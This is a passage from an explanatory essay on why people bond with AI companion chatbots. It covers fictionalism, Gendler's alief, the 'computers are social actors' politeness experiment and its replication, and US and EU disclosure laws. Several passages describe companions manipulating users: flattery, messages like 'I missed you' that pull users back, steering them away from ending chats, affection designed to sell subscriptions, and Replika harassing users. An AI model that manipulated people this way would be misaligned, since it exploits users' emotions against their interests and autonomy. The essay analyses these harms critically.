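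These statements fit fictionalism well, but there are only a few of them, most come from press interviews, and the philosophers chose them because they fit. A person who tells a reporter that it's like reading romance novels may also be trying to avoid ridicule. More generally, Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, argues that people may be poor at noticing whether they are treating a robot as a depiction of someone, so their reports about it may be incomplete or wrong. The same presumably applies to chatbots.

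Ayrin's remark also has a second half. She went on to say that the effects Leo has on her life are real.

### The argument that make-believe protects people

Fictionalism suggests a better version of the common-sense view that knowledge protects. The simple version says that knowing a companion is software weakens what people feel, and most philosophical accounts of fiction give that little support. The fictionalist version allows the feelings to be as strong as you like and says that knowledge contains them. Nobody has to stop crying at the film, because the crying changes nothing outside the cinema. The argument runs:

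1. Users know that there is no mind behind the companion's words.
2. Their feelings for the companion belong to a game of make-believe.
3. What is true in the game stays separate from what they believe and choose outside it.
4. So the companion has little influence on their lives outside the game.

Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, write that some philosophers are not very worried about empathetic chatbots, and they connect this attitude with fictionalism. But the leading fictionalists do not conclude that there is little to worry about. Mallory calls people's dealings with chatbots "epistemically innocent", but this means only that they need not involve false beliefs; they could still be harmful. Krueger and Roberts take no position on whether emotional investment in AI is good, and they suggest that companies may owe a special duty of care to users who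 come to depend on it. Roberts thinks that little is at stake morally when people talk to AI characters, but he is referring to what people owe the AI, and he is worried about what the AI may do to people.

Voinea and colleagues accept the fictionalist view that users are playing make-believe, but they use it to argue that companies are morally responsible for foreseeable harm that results from the make-believe.

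### Do users know that there is no mind?

Not every user accepts the first premise, since more than a quarter of the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* called AI sentient. A user who believes this is not pretending when she takes her companion's sadness seriously.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) reports a "striking increase" in how often people attribute mentality to AI, but in the surveys, the share of US adults who call some AI sentient has hardly changed since 2021. Both findings could be right, because mentality also includes beliefs and intentions, and a person can think that a chatbot wants something without thinking that it feels anything.

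Some philosophers think that people who see a mind in their AI companion may be correct. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the characters people talk to plausibly have beliefs, desires and intentions, and do not treat these characters as fictional ones like Frodo Baggins. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that, roughly, a thing has a mind if treating it as having one is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour accurately. Its beliefs and desires are then "real patterns", because a description that mentions them predicts the behaviour well and is much shorter than a description of all the physical parts.

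They compare AI characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man called Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each had to predict Wilson's behaviour from Wilson's supposed thoughts, the brothers would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing unless something pushes it. An AI character responds, so two users who expect it to refuse a request will find out whether it does, and will correct their expectations in the same way.

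A character in a role-playing game also responds to other players, though it has no mind of its own. When Roberta plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons & Dragons, another player can predict the queen's behavior by considering what the queen wants. But he can predict it at least as well by considering what Roberta wants and how she pictures the queen, so he doesn't need to assume the queen has a mind. Keeling and Street argue that an AI character has no equivalent of Roberta behind it, because different models may write successive parts of one conversation, and a model seems to have no unified psychology apart from the characters it produces. If the conversation involves any mind besides the user's, it must therefore be the character's.

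The argument is ingenious, but it depends on Dennett's view, and Keeling and Street defend that view's consequences for AI but not the view itself. The argument will not persuade someone who, like Roberts, thinks that a mind needs more than predictable behaviour. In the abstract of his paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he asks how a digital system could have the feelings, perceptions and bodily sensations that seem tied to a living body.

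Keeling and Street also leave open whether AI characters are conscious, so Leo could have something like desires and still feel nothing for Ayrin. Their view would still be a problem for the protective argument, because users cannot know that a companion has no mind if it does have one. It also suggests that a user who treats everything her companion "wants" as pretence may fail to notice a real pattern in its behaviour, such as steering her away from ending the conversation.

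### Do the feelings belong to a game?

Users who know that an AI is artificial could still have feelings that aren't part of any make-believe, just as a man with a phobia can know that a dog is gentle and still fear it. The most developed account of how people can be friendly towards something they know is a machine concerns robots. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) propose that people understand a social robot much as they understand a ventriloquist's dummy. People perceive the physical machine, take it as depicting a character, and imagine that they are dealing with the character. Clark and Fischer put Siri and Alexa in the same class.

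Their opening example is a robot called Smooth, which brings water to three Danish adults and addresses them in English. When it says "Cheers!", a woman lifts her glass and says "Cheers" back, although the robot has no arms and cannot drink. She then turns to the others and speaks Danish in front of it, which would be rude if Smooth were a person. One of the men shows no interest in playing along and walks round the back to see what the robot is carrying. The woman seems to join a game of make-believe and then leave it, while the man seems never to join.

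Many of the 29 published commentaries on the paper disagreed. Eng, Chi and Gray objected that people who interact with robots see them as real social agents, not as depictions. Clark and Fischer (2023) reply in *On depicting social agents* that saying people see a robot "as" a real agent implies that it isn't one, so the critics must agree that it only depicts one.

But this reply concerns only the robot. A walker who sees a rope as a snake is not pretending, and the rope is not depicting anything. Even if a chatbot is a mere character, its users may not treat it as one, and finding out whether they do requires evidence about users.

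Blatter and Weber-Guskar (2023), in *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots*, raise the harder problem that some people's emotions towards robots move them to act as ordinary emotions do, which one would not expect of feelings about a film. They think the depiction account can survive this. Clark and Fischer answer that emotions about depicted scenes are real and that people do act on them. Clark, for example, says he shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, can likewise consider it part of the family while recognising that it is artificial.

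This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people are engaging with a depiction, but it does not support the claim that knowing the AI is artificial limits the effects of the feeling. If an emotion felt during make-believe can be real and can move people to act, then we cannot infer what it will lead them to do from the fact that it arose in make-believe.

Clark and Fischer also say that people stay immersed in a depicted scene while it goes smoothly, and notice the physical prop again when something goes wrong, such as when an actor forgets a line or a robot suddenly stops. ELIZA interrupted its users' immersion every few sentences. A modern companion that writes fluently and remembers last week's conversation gives its user far fewer reminders that it is a machine.

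### What leaves the game

The claim that the game stays separate from real life is the weakest part of the argument, and the best reason to doubt it comes from Mallory, a fictionalist. He needed to explain how people learn facts from chatbots, so his theory has to allow information from the game to carry over into real life.

Mallory draws on Walton's distinction between two uses of make-believe. Readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories are mostly interested in the content, and Baker Street matters to them because Holmes lives there. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot wants the listener to imagine a boot, but only to learn where a real town is. Mallory thinks people often use chatbots in the second way, as they do pocket calculators. A calculator knows nothing about numbers, but people ask it questions and accept its answers within a kind of game, then rely on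 the result when they pay the bill.

A user can trust a calculator because its output reliably matches the right answer. Pretending that a chatbot is speaking doesn't make its output reliable. So if users can learn true things through make-believe, they can also pick up false beliefs the same way, and knowing that no one is speaking won't let them tell the difference. Mallory accepts that how far to trust a chatbot is a separate question, which depends on its design and training data.

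Roberts points out that AI characters can follow the news, sports results and opinion polls and offer opinions about them. According to the University of Exeter, he warns that a character can seem likeable and persuasive without being reliable, and so lead people to believe false or unethical things.

Novels mix fact and invention as well. Readers of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* can learn how Russians dressed in the nineteenth century without concluding that Prince Myshkin existed. But they have long practice at separating the two, and the conventions of the genre help them. Users of AI companions have no such conventions. Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, tells them that "everything Characters say is made up". Taken literally, the notice is false, since a character can correctly name the capital of Burkina Faso. Users are right not to take it literally, but they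 then have to decide for themselves which statements to believe.

Users also have to decide how to treat what a companion says about them. When Mr Darcy tells Elizabeth Bennet that he loves her, the reader has no reason to think differently about herself, but when Leo praises Ayrin, the praise is about Ayrin. Roberts calls such fictions "self-involving". If a companion tells its user that her sister is jealous of her, the speaker may be imaginary, but the sister is real, and the claim could affect how the user treats her.

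Users who are playing make-believe can spend real money without holding any false belief. Justice Everywhere's *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?* describes a man who understands that his chatbot girlfriend is a bot, while its displays of emotion are designed to make him buy the premium version. He may regard the subscription as the price of a good story, as people do when they buy the next volume of a series. But he may know that the chatbot is artificial without knowing that someone designed its affection to sell the subscription.

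### How a companion differs from a novel

Even novels can influence what readers do in real life. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported a rise in suicides among young men, apparently because the men identified with its hero. Voinea and colleagues take their title from the book and ask what changes when the character can talk. They compare novels, video games and chatbots, whose differences affect how well a user can keep the fiction separate from her life.

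| | Novel | Video game | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the content? | The author, until publication | The developer, who can update the game, and players within its rules | The user and the chatbot together, within limits that the company can change |
| Does it respond? | No | Yes, within set rules | Yes, to anything the user types |
| Whose story is it? | The same story for every reader | A shared world that players can partly alter | Often the user's own |
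| When does it stop? | At the last page | Usually at the end of a level or mission, though some online worlds run on | At no set point |

When a book ends, readers can think about it and leave the mood it put them in. Conversations with an AI companion have no set ending, and people can have them at work or over dinner. This difference is one of degree, since some soap operas have run for decades, but a soap opera is off the air most of the day and doesn't reply to its viewers.

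Voinea and colleagues call companion chatbots "leaky" fiction. A novel's cover and chapter headings and a video game's loading screens remind people where the fiction begins, but a companion's messages arrive in an app that looks almost exactly like the one people use to text their friends. Many chatbots also remember earlier conversations, agree with the user too much and appeal to the small obligations of friendship. A companion may write "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". The line is touching within the game, but it also gives the user a reason to write the next day, which affects how they spend their real time.

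An AI company can see how people respond to a character and adjust it accordingly, whereas Goethe could not watch people read *Werther* or rewrite it as they read. This power can serve a good purpose, as when Replika's makers reduced its capacity for erotic role-play after it had sexually harassed users. But Voinea and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives also shape the designs that make the fiction leak into real life. In Walton's account, people play by rules about what to imagine. With an AI character, the company can change the prop during the game, for reasons the player may never learn.

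Voinea and colleagues think that some users, probably most, can keep the fiction separate from their lives. They worry more about children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles. They base this judgement on how companions work and do not estimate how many people lose track of the fiction. But their argument would also apply to many users who never lose track of it, since a person can know where the fiction ends and still arrange her evenings around it.

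Friend and Goffin argue that fictionalism offers some insight into the ethical worries about chatbots, which they list as emotional dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion, but does not resolve them. Only delusion requires a mistake about what is real, which makes it hard to use fictionalism to dismiss the others. People can depend on a character, or lose money through their affection for it, without any false beliefs about it. Stark (2024), in *Animation and Artificial Intelligence*, also regards chatbots as animated characters, and lists the manipulation of an audience's emotions among the characteristic features of animation. Filmgoers who know that Bambi's mother is an animated character still cry when she dies, and the film-makers want only the price of a ticket from them.

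## The view that social feeling does not wait for belief

Kendall Walton thought that Charles, who shrieks at the green slime, was playing a game of make-believe. Tamar Gendler argues, more simply, that the sight of something coming at him sets off a habitual reaction, whatever he believes about it. If she is right, people can warm to an AI companion without believing, or even pretending, that anyone is there. Communication researchers at Stanford came to a similar view in the 1990s through experiments with computers, though the best known has since failed to replicate.

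### Alief

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass-floored walkway extending 70 feet from the canyon's rim, over a drop of thousands of feet. Soon after it opened in 2007, a reporter saw one visitor clutching the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) argues that visitors who walk to the middle must believe the glass will hold, because nobody would step onto it with the slightest doubt. But they are also in another state, which she calls an alief and expresses roughly as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

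An alief links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk these are the look of a cliff edge, fear, and an urge to step back. A sight or thought sets off all three together, because the person's own experience or that of her ancestors has linked them. The alief makes her more likely to act, but she may still not do so. Learning that there is no danger would normally end a belief in danger, but the alief can remain.

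Gendler describes leaving her wallet at home in New Haven and borrowing cash from a friend at a meeting in Baltimore. While explaining that she needed the money because she had no wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She would have bet that it was in New Haven. She had not forgotten this, since she was talking about it at the time, and she wasn't checking her bag just in case.

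Her most useful example about labels comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin. As Gendler describes it, people watched an experimenter pour sugar from one container into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from the second bottle, though less so than people in an earlier study whose label simply read "sodium cyanide". They believed the bottle held sugar, and the label asked them to imagine it without poison, so neither belief nor imagination easily explains their reluctance. Reading the word "cyanide" seems to have been enough to cause it. On Gendler's interpretation, nobody was entertaining the thought that the bottle held poison, so alief differs here from the thought theory.

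Some of her other evidence now looks weaker. She relied on experiments in which people unscrambled sentences containing words such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", and then walked more slowly to the elevator. She considered the general phenomenon established "beyond any reasonable doubt", but other psychologists later failed to reproduce the walking result. Her Skywalk and wallet examples do not depend on these experiments.

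### A message that reads "I missed you"

Gendler's account is easy to apply to chatbots, though she was not writing about them. Suppose a user opens her companion app after two days away and finds the message "I missed you".

1. She understands the words as soon as she sees them, before she thinks about what produced them.
2. All her life these words have come from people who were glad to see her, so they bring to mind someone who has been waiting.
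3. She feels warmth, and perhaps some guilt for having stayed away.
4. She is ready to do what people usually do next, which is to apologise or to write that she missed the other person too.
5. Throughout, she believes that a program produced the sentence and that nobody was waiting. She would bet money on it.
6. She may write the apology, or she may close the app.

Knowing that a message came from an AI does not cancel the warmth a person feels on reading it, because the warmth never depended on her beliefs about the sender. That knowledge may still affect what she finally does.

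How people react to a warm message depends on its setting and on what has usually followed similar messages. Emails from online shops that say "We miss you!" warm hardly anyone, because people have read so many that they associate them with discount codes. A companion's message may use almost the same words, but it looks like a text from a friend, and if the user answers it, more kind words follow. Gendler accepts that people can change an alief by getting used to something, as someone who crossed the glass every day presumably would. By the same process, months with a companion could strengthen the reaction. In both cases the change comes from repeated experience, and the person may not have learned any new facts.

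### Does alief only rename familiar states?

The main objection to alief is that it is a new word for a mixture of things that psychologists already recognised. Eric Mandelbaum's *Against Alief* presents this as a dilemma about what an alief contains. If it contains a proposition, something that can be true or false, it is hard to tell from a belief, since the belief that there is a tiger in your bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run. If it contains only a chain of associated ideas, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", it cannot explain why Rozin's participants avoided one particular glass, because the chain doesn't represent that glass as the dangerous one. Kwong's *Resisting Aliefs* (2012) also argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases.

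Gendler had answered a version of this objection in a footnote. We need three terms to describe an alief, but that does not show that it is made of three states. It may be a more basic state, present in an infant who links its mother, comfort and the movements of feeding, and separate beliefs and desires may develop out of it later. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, explains that if reactions do come in ready-made bundles, the idea would help explain why people sometimes have a feeling or an urge that they would never have chosen separately. But Nagel also notes that the parts seem to work in sequence on the Skywalk, where the sight of the drop causes anxiety and the anxiety causes hesitation. That suggests explaining the behaviour by its parts, and Gendler allows this kind of explanation as well as explanation by the whole alief.

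Whether the user's reaction is one state or three matters little for AI companions, because both sides accept that people tremble on glass they believe is safe. Albahari (2014) takes a middle position, that alief is real but explains less than Gendler thinks. Schwitzgebel (2008) offers a rival account that would change the argument more. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he argues that someone who sincerely asserts one thing and regularly acts as if it were false is in an in-between state, so that it isn't quite right to say she believes it. On this view, a user who says that her companion feels nothing, and then spends every evening cheering it up, only half believes what she says. Her behaviour could not show that knowledge fails to protect people, because she doesn't fully have the knowledge. Visitors to the Skywalk show that they believe the glass is safe by trusting their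 lives to it, but few companion users ever have to risk anything on the belief that nobody is there.

### The politeness experiment

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues studied whether people follow social rules with machines, in a programme that became known as "computers are social actors". In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) describe taking a finding about how people treat one another, replacing one of the people with a computer and running the experiment again. By 1996 they had 35 studies of computers, television and other media. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* summarises one line of this research, in which people cooperated more with a computer on their own colour team than with one on the other team.

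Their most famous experiment tested a rule about manners. Ed Koch, when he was mayor of New York, liked to ask crowds, "How am I doing?" People tend to give the mayor a kinder answer than they give a pollster who asks about him. The answers the mayor gets should also be more alike, because honest opinions vary more than polite ones.

Reeves and Nass invited 22 people to a laboratory, one at a time, to learn from a computer that showed only text and buttons on a black-and-white screen. It presented 20 facts about American life, such as that 30% of teenagers kiss on the first date. It then gave a test, marked the answers and displayed praise for its own teaching. Half of the participants rated the computer on the same machine, and the others answered identical questions on a different computer across the room. Both groups judged how well 22 words, such as "helpful" and "friendly", described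 the session.

The people who answered on the same computer rated it better on 20 of the 22 words, and their answers varied less. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reports average ratings of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one. When Reeves and Nass explained their prediction, every participant said confidently that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer, and never would. All of them used computers daily, and many wrote programs.

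In a second version, people who answered on paper were as frank as those who had used the other computer. In a third, the computer spoke in a recorded human voice, and people were no more polite than when it used plain text. Reeves and Nass concluded that people respond socially to very slight cues, automatically and without noticing.

Reeves and Nass considered two other explanations. Participants might have been polite to the programmer, but none said they had thought about one. Those who had used two computers also assumed that the same person had programmed both, so regard for that person should have made them equally polite on either machine. Participants might instead have been playing make-believe, but none reported doing so. This reply to the second explanation is weak because Reeves and Nass accept what participants said about pretending after rejecting what they said about politeness.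 If people can be polite without noticing, they can presumably play along without noticing, as Krueger and Roberts think they do.

The experiment also had no group with a human tutor, so although it could show that people applied a rule of politeness to a computer, it couldn't show that they were as polite to it as they would have been to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) made that kind of comparison and found that people's beliefs about an interviewer did change how they behaved. People worked harder to engage and appease an interviewer they thought was human than a computer interviewer. The computer scientist Paul Dourish, reviewing *The Media Equation*, accepted its results but doubted that they justified the conclusion that media equal real life.

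### Why anthropomorphism might be hard to resist

Reeves and Nass explained their results by evolution. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that human beings have existed, they argue, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people evolved to respond at once. Television and computers are far too recent for that to have changed. (This overlooks dogs, which have behaved socially around people for thousands of years.)

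Reinecke adds an argument about the costs of different mistakes. Someone who hears a rustle in the grass can mistake the wind for a predator or a predator for the wind. Suppose the first mistake costs 1 unit of effort and the second costs 100. If *p* is the chance that it is a predator, running away is the cheaper policy whenever

100 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true for any chance above 1 in 101. An animal could be wrong about the grass 99 times in 100 and still be doing the sensible thing. Language may be an especially strong sign of an agent. Reinecke cites studies in which babies who could not yet talk treated communication as a better sign of agency than looking like an agent.

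The argument about the grass explains a quick first reaction better than a lasting one. A person who sees that it was only the wind calms down, but a user of an AI companion can know for months that a machine writes the messages and still respond emotionally. It is also less clear what our ancestors would have lost by ignoring a kind remark, though the loss may have been large in small groups that depended on cooperation.

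Social responses to a chatbot are hard to resist, but not impossible. Reinecke thinks that design choices, such as whether a chatbot calls itself "I", affect how far people anthropomorphise it. Reeves and Nass accept that people can think their way out of a social response. They say that repeating "it's only a movie" helps a frightened viewer, although it makes the plot hard to follow. Carroll thought that frightened viewers don't even try this. Reeves and Nass add that such thinking takes effort, is difficult to keep up, and tends to fail when people are tired or busy. A user would therefore be less able to resist at the end of a long day, when many people want company.

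### The experiment thirty years later

If the politeness effect came from how human brains evolved, it should not have disappeared in 30 years. Heyselaar tested this in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original script closely. A desktop computer taught the same kind of facts and praised itself. It referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I", and used no language that suggested emotions. Then 74 people rated the computer on that same machine, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room.

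| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, original study | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, 2022 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of answers, original study | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of answers, 2022 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The new study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a difference as big as the original one, though it could have missed a small one. Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors. She attributes the original result to novelty. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly used computers for email and word processing, so a machine that taught them and commented on its own work was new.

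She also mentions that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now expect computers to be connected, and so assumed the first could see what they typed on the second. Both of her groups gave average ratings close to those of the original polite group, which fits this explanation rather well. But comparing Dutch students in 2022 with American students 30 years earlier is weak evidence. A paper questionnaire would have been a better check, but Heyselaar left out that part of the original study.

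Novelty explains the wider evidence less well than Heyselaar suggests. Looser replications found social responses to a voice navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. She says the effect appeared when the technology was new and not when it was familiar. But very few people had talked to a chatbot in 2003, and if chatbots counted as familiar then, novelty could explain almost any result.

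AI companions differ from her desktop computer in the ways that should matter most: they write "I", remember the user and express feelings. For this reason, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) cites her result but still expects people to respond socially to language models. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) also starts from the theory, and assumes that telling people they are dealing with an AI leaves the humanlike cues in place but may change how people interpret them. Both expectations are reasonable starting points for research, but neither replaces repeating the politeness experiment. Researchers could easily do this with a language model by having half of the users rate a chatbot in the chat itself and the other half on a separate form.

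Some researchers have revised the theory instead. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) explains that, in this revised view, people who use such systems a lot may stop applying rules from human relationships and develop separate ones for machines. A long-term user could then be fond of her companion in a way she learned from it, without ever mistaking it for a person. Correcting a mistaken belief about what it is would not change such a feeling.

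### The comparison with visual illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Measuring the lines doesn't change how they look. But a carpenter who has measured them can cut two boards of equal length despite the illusion.

Gendler describes a similar case, in which she imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a chasm and that the only way across is a glass bridge. She thinks she would cross it with her eyes open because she believes it is safe, but would still hesitate and shudder. In the same way, a user who knows that an AI is artificial may feel touched every time she reads "I missed you" and still never cancel dinner with a friend because of it. Her feeling alone does not show that she fails to act on what she knows.

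The comparison understates the user's difficulty. The carpenter can check the boards with a ruler, but a user can't measure how much of her trust in a companion's advice comes from its kindness, so she doesn't know how much to discount. The companion's warmth is also pleasant, which gives her a reason to keep typing, whereas the illusion gives the carpenter no reason to want unequal boards. If she knows that nobody missed her, she knows that leaving will hurt no one, but it doesn't follow that she should leave. Crossing the bridge is also a single deliberate, high-stakes act, while a companion user makes many small choices, such as whether to send one more message before bed. Gendler concludes that belief matters in the ultimate regulation of behaviour but plays a much smaller part from moment to moment.

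The politeness experiment was so important because Reeves and Nass recorded how people acted, not only how they felt. Their participants knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt, but they still rated it more kindly when they answered on that same computer than when they answered elsewhere. Heyselaar's participants showed no such politeness.

To show that knowing a partner is an AI doesn't guide what people do, researchers would need to offer a choice in which that knowledge gives people a clear reason to act differently. Suppose people chat by text for 20 minutes and then lose some of their pay for each extra minute they stay. When they try to leave, half get a plain goodbye and half get a message that their partner will be lonely without them. Within each half, some people believe that their partner is human. The rest know that it is an AI, think that it can't be lonely, and have bet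 on both beliefs. The plea gives a reason to stay only to the people who believe that their partner is human.

If the plea keeps the misled people for six extra minutes but the informed people for only one, then knowledge removes most of its effect on behaviour, even if the informed people say they felt very touched, whereas six extra minutes in both groups would mean that knowledge made no difference to what people did. The researchers would also have to ask the informed people whether they had wanted to leave, because someone who gladly pays for a few more minutes of pleasant conversation has not made a mistake.

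## Whether to remind users: disclosure laws and the argument that they backfire

If a companion chatbot's kind words affect people whatever they believe about it, reminding them that it is an AI may do little to protect them, though many legislators expect it to help. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve US states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All twelve require some form of identity disclosure, and some also require reminders, which repeat the disclosure to a person who has already had it. Two researchers argued in February 2026 that reminders may not work and could make lonely users worse off.

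### Why legislators want disclosure

Neither New York's 2025 law nor California's SB 243 includes findings that explain the reasons for it, so the arguments for these laws have to come from their supporters.

Part of the case for disclosure is about what companies owe people. Newsday reported that Clyde Vanel, who introduced an early version of New York's law in the state Assembly, said that making AI identify itself and respond properly in a crisis is "about saving lives and promoting transparency". Transparency can matter even if it changes nobody's feelings. A company wrongs a user if it lets her spend months confiding in what she believes is a woman in another city, even if she is happy throughout. No experiment on attachment could refute this argument, but it only supports telling her once, clearly and at the start, and not reminding her three hours later.

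Supporters of reminders can also argue that people who know a program wrote a message can discount what it says. They need not take "I understand exactly how you feel" as a report of sympathy. But this too works by correcting a mistake, so a reminder would prompt little further discounting in a user who has known that the app is artificial since she downloaded it.

Repeated reminders need a different defence, and Alex Bores, another member of the Assembly, offered one. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), he accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but says that "you start to treat it like it is a human". He argues that a reminder interrupts the process of attachment. The governor's office likewise described the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use", in an announcement that Flack Broadcasting reposted as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI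 Companions Operating in New York State*.

The users Bores describes, like the people Tamar Gendler describes, believe one thing but respond out of habit to another. He is more hopeful than she is that recalling the belief will weaken the response. If Noël Carroll is right about attention, any benefit of a reminder might come from the interruption rather than its wording.

### What the laws require

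New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It applies to systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the company must give a clear notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours during it. The notice must say that the user "is not communicating with a human". Companies that break the rule risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

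People sometimes quote a stronger version of the New York notice. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, says the notice also states that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That wording comes from Vanel's bill, New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), and the legislature did not enact it. The codified text in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026) does not mention emotion.

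Replika users who think that AI is sentient can agree with every word of the enacted notice. The missing sentence in Vanel's wording would have contradicted their belief, but it would also have made companies state as fact something that experts still dispute.

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) treats adults and minors differently. A company must notify an adult only if its chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it was human. A company that openly sells an app as an AI girlfriend may therefore never have to notify an adult. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are dealing with an AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

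Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, resembles California's rule for adults. Providers must design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. They must tell people by the first interaction, and the article does not require them to repeat the disclosure.

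| Rule | Who must get a notice? | How often? |
|---|---|---|
| New York (2025) | Every user of an AI companion | At the start, then at least every three hours |
| California SB 243, adults | Users whom the chatbot would otherwise mislead, if they are reasonable | No set interval |
| California SB 243, minors | Every user the company knows to be a minor | A disclosure, then reminders at least every three hours |
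| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Everyone, unless it is obvious that the system is an AI | By the first interaction |

Hawaii's law is also in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues, who are lawyers, found that some of the twelve states require a notice only at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices during long conversations. Washington goes furthest, since companies there must also stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, gives a higher total, 16 states by the end of July, presumably because it counts chatbot laws of every kind.

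A reminder every three hours misses some users. Someone who talks to her AI companion for forty minutes every evening sees only the opening notice. Someone who turns to a general assistant for comfort may see no notice at all, because New York exempts systems that companies mainly design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that people often turn to general-purpose chatbots when they are alone and emotionally vulnerable. Her organisation, the research institute Data & Society, had spent over a year interviewing users, therapists and developers.

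### Newer laws go beyond notices

On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, which sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law also amends the section of California's code that contains the SB 243 notices (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*), so the rules described above are the 2025 version.

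Time limits could make the three-hour reminder largely irrelevant for children. *AB 2023* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses a parallel bill that proposed default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. A child with those settings would never talk long enough to see the reminder.

New York went further in October, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law banning a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From 1 January 2027, an AI companion may not flatter minors, make emotional appeals to them or suggest that it has a personal relationship with them. It also may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions.

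New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies this last ban to any "real or fictional individual or character". A company could therefore break the law by offering a fifteen-year-old a chatbot that plays a lovesick Mr Darcy, even if she knows that he comes from a novel. Chatbot fictionalists would say that she is playing make-believe and has not been deceived, but New York's lawmakers have decided that this is not enough when the user is a child.

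The October law leaves the 2025 reminders in place, so New York still allows an AI companion to write "I missed you" to an adult directly below a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that states are moving past basic disclosure to regulate how chatbots are built. She also warned that several categories in the new law are vague, so it is hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from banned behaviour.

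### The argument that reminders backfire

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, made the case against mandatory reminders in an opinion paper, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. Their argument, as UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* presents it, goes roughly as follows:

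1. People in relationships with chatbots already know that they are not human.
2. They confide in chatbots partly for that reason, because they think a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them.
3. Confiding in someone, or something, makes people feel closer to it.
4. Reminding people that the companion isn't human may therefore lead them to confide more and become more attached.
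5. If the companion is the only one who makes a user feel less alone, the reminder may instead make her feel lonelier.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that reminders may be useful in some situations, but that companies need to choose the wording and timing carefully.

### Users know, but how many?

There is good evidence that most users know they are talking to a machine. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite several studies of people who knew this and became strongly attached anyway. Oduro writes that the people Data & Society spoke to were not confused about what chatbots are and still found comfort in them.

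Interviews are a poor way to find out how many people are confused, though, because someone who agrees to discuss her chatbot with a researcher has probably thought more than most people about what it is. Campos-Castillo is right that awareness "does not prevent" strong attachments, but it may still weaken them.

### Is it easier to confide in a machine?

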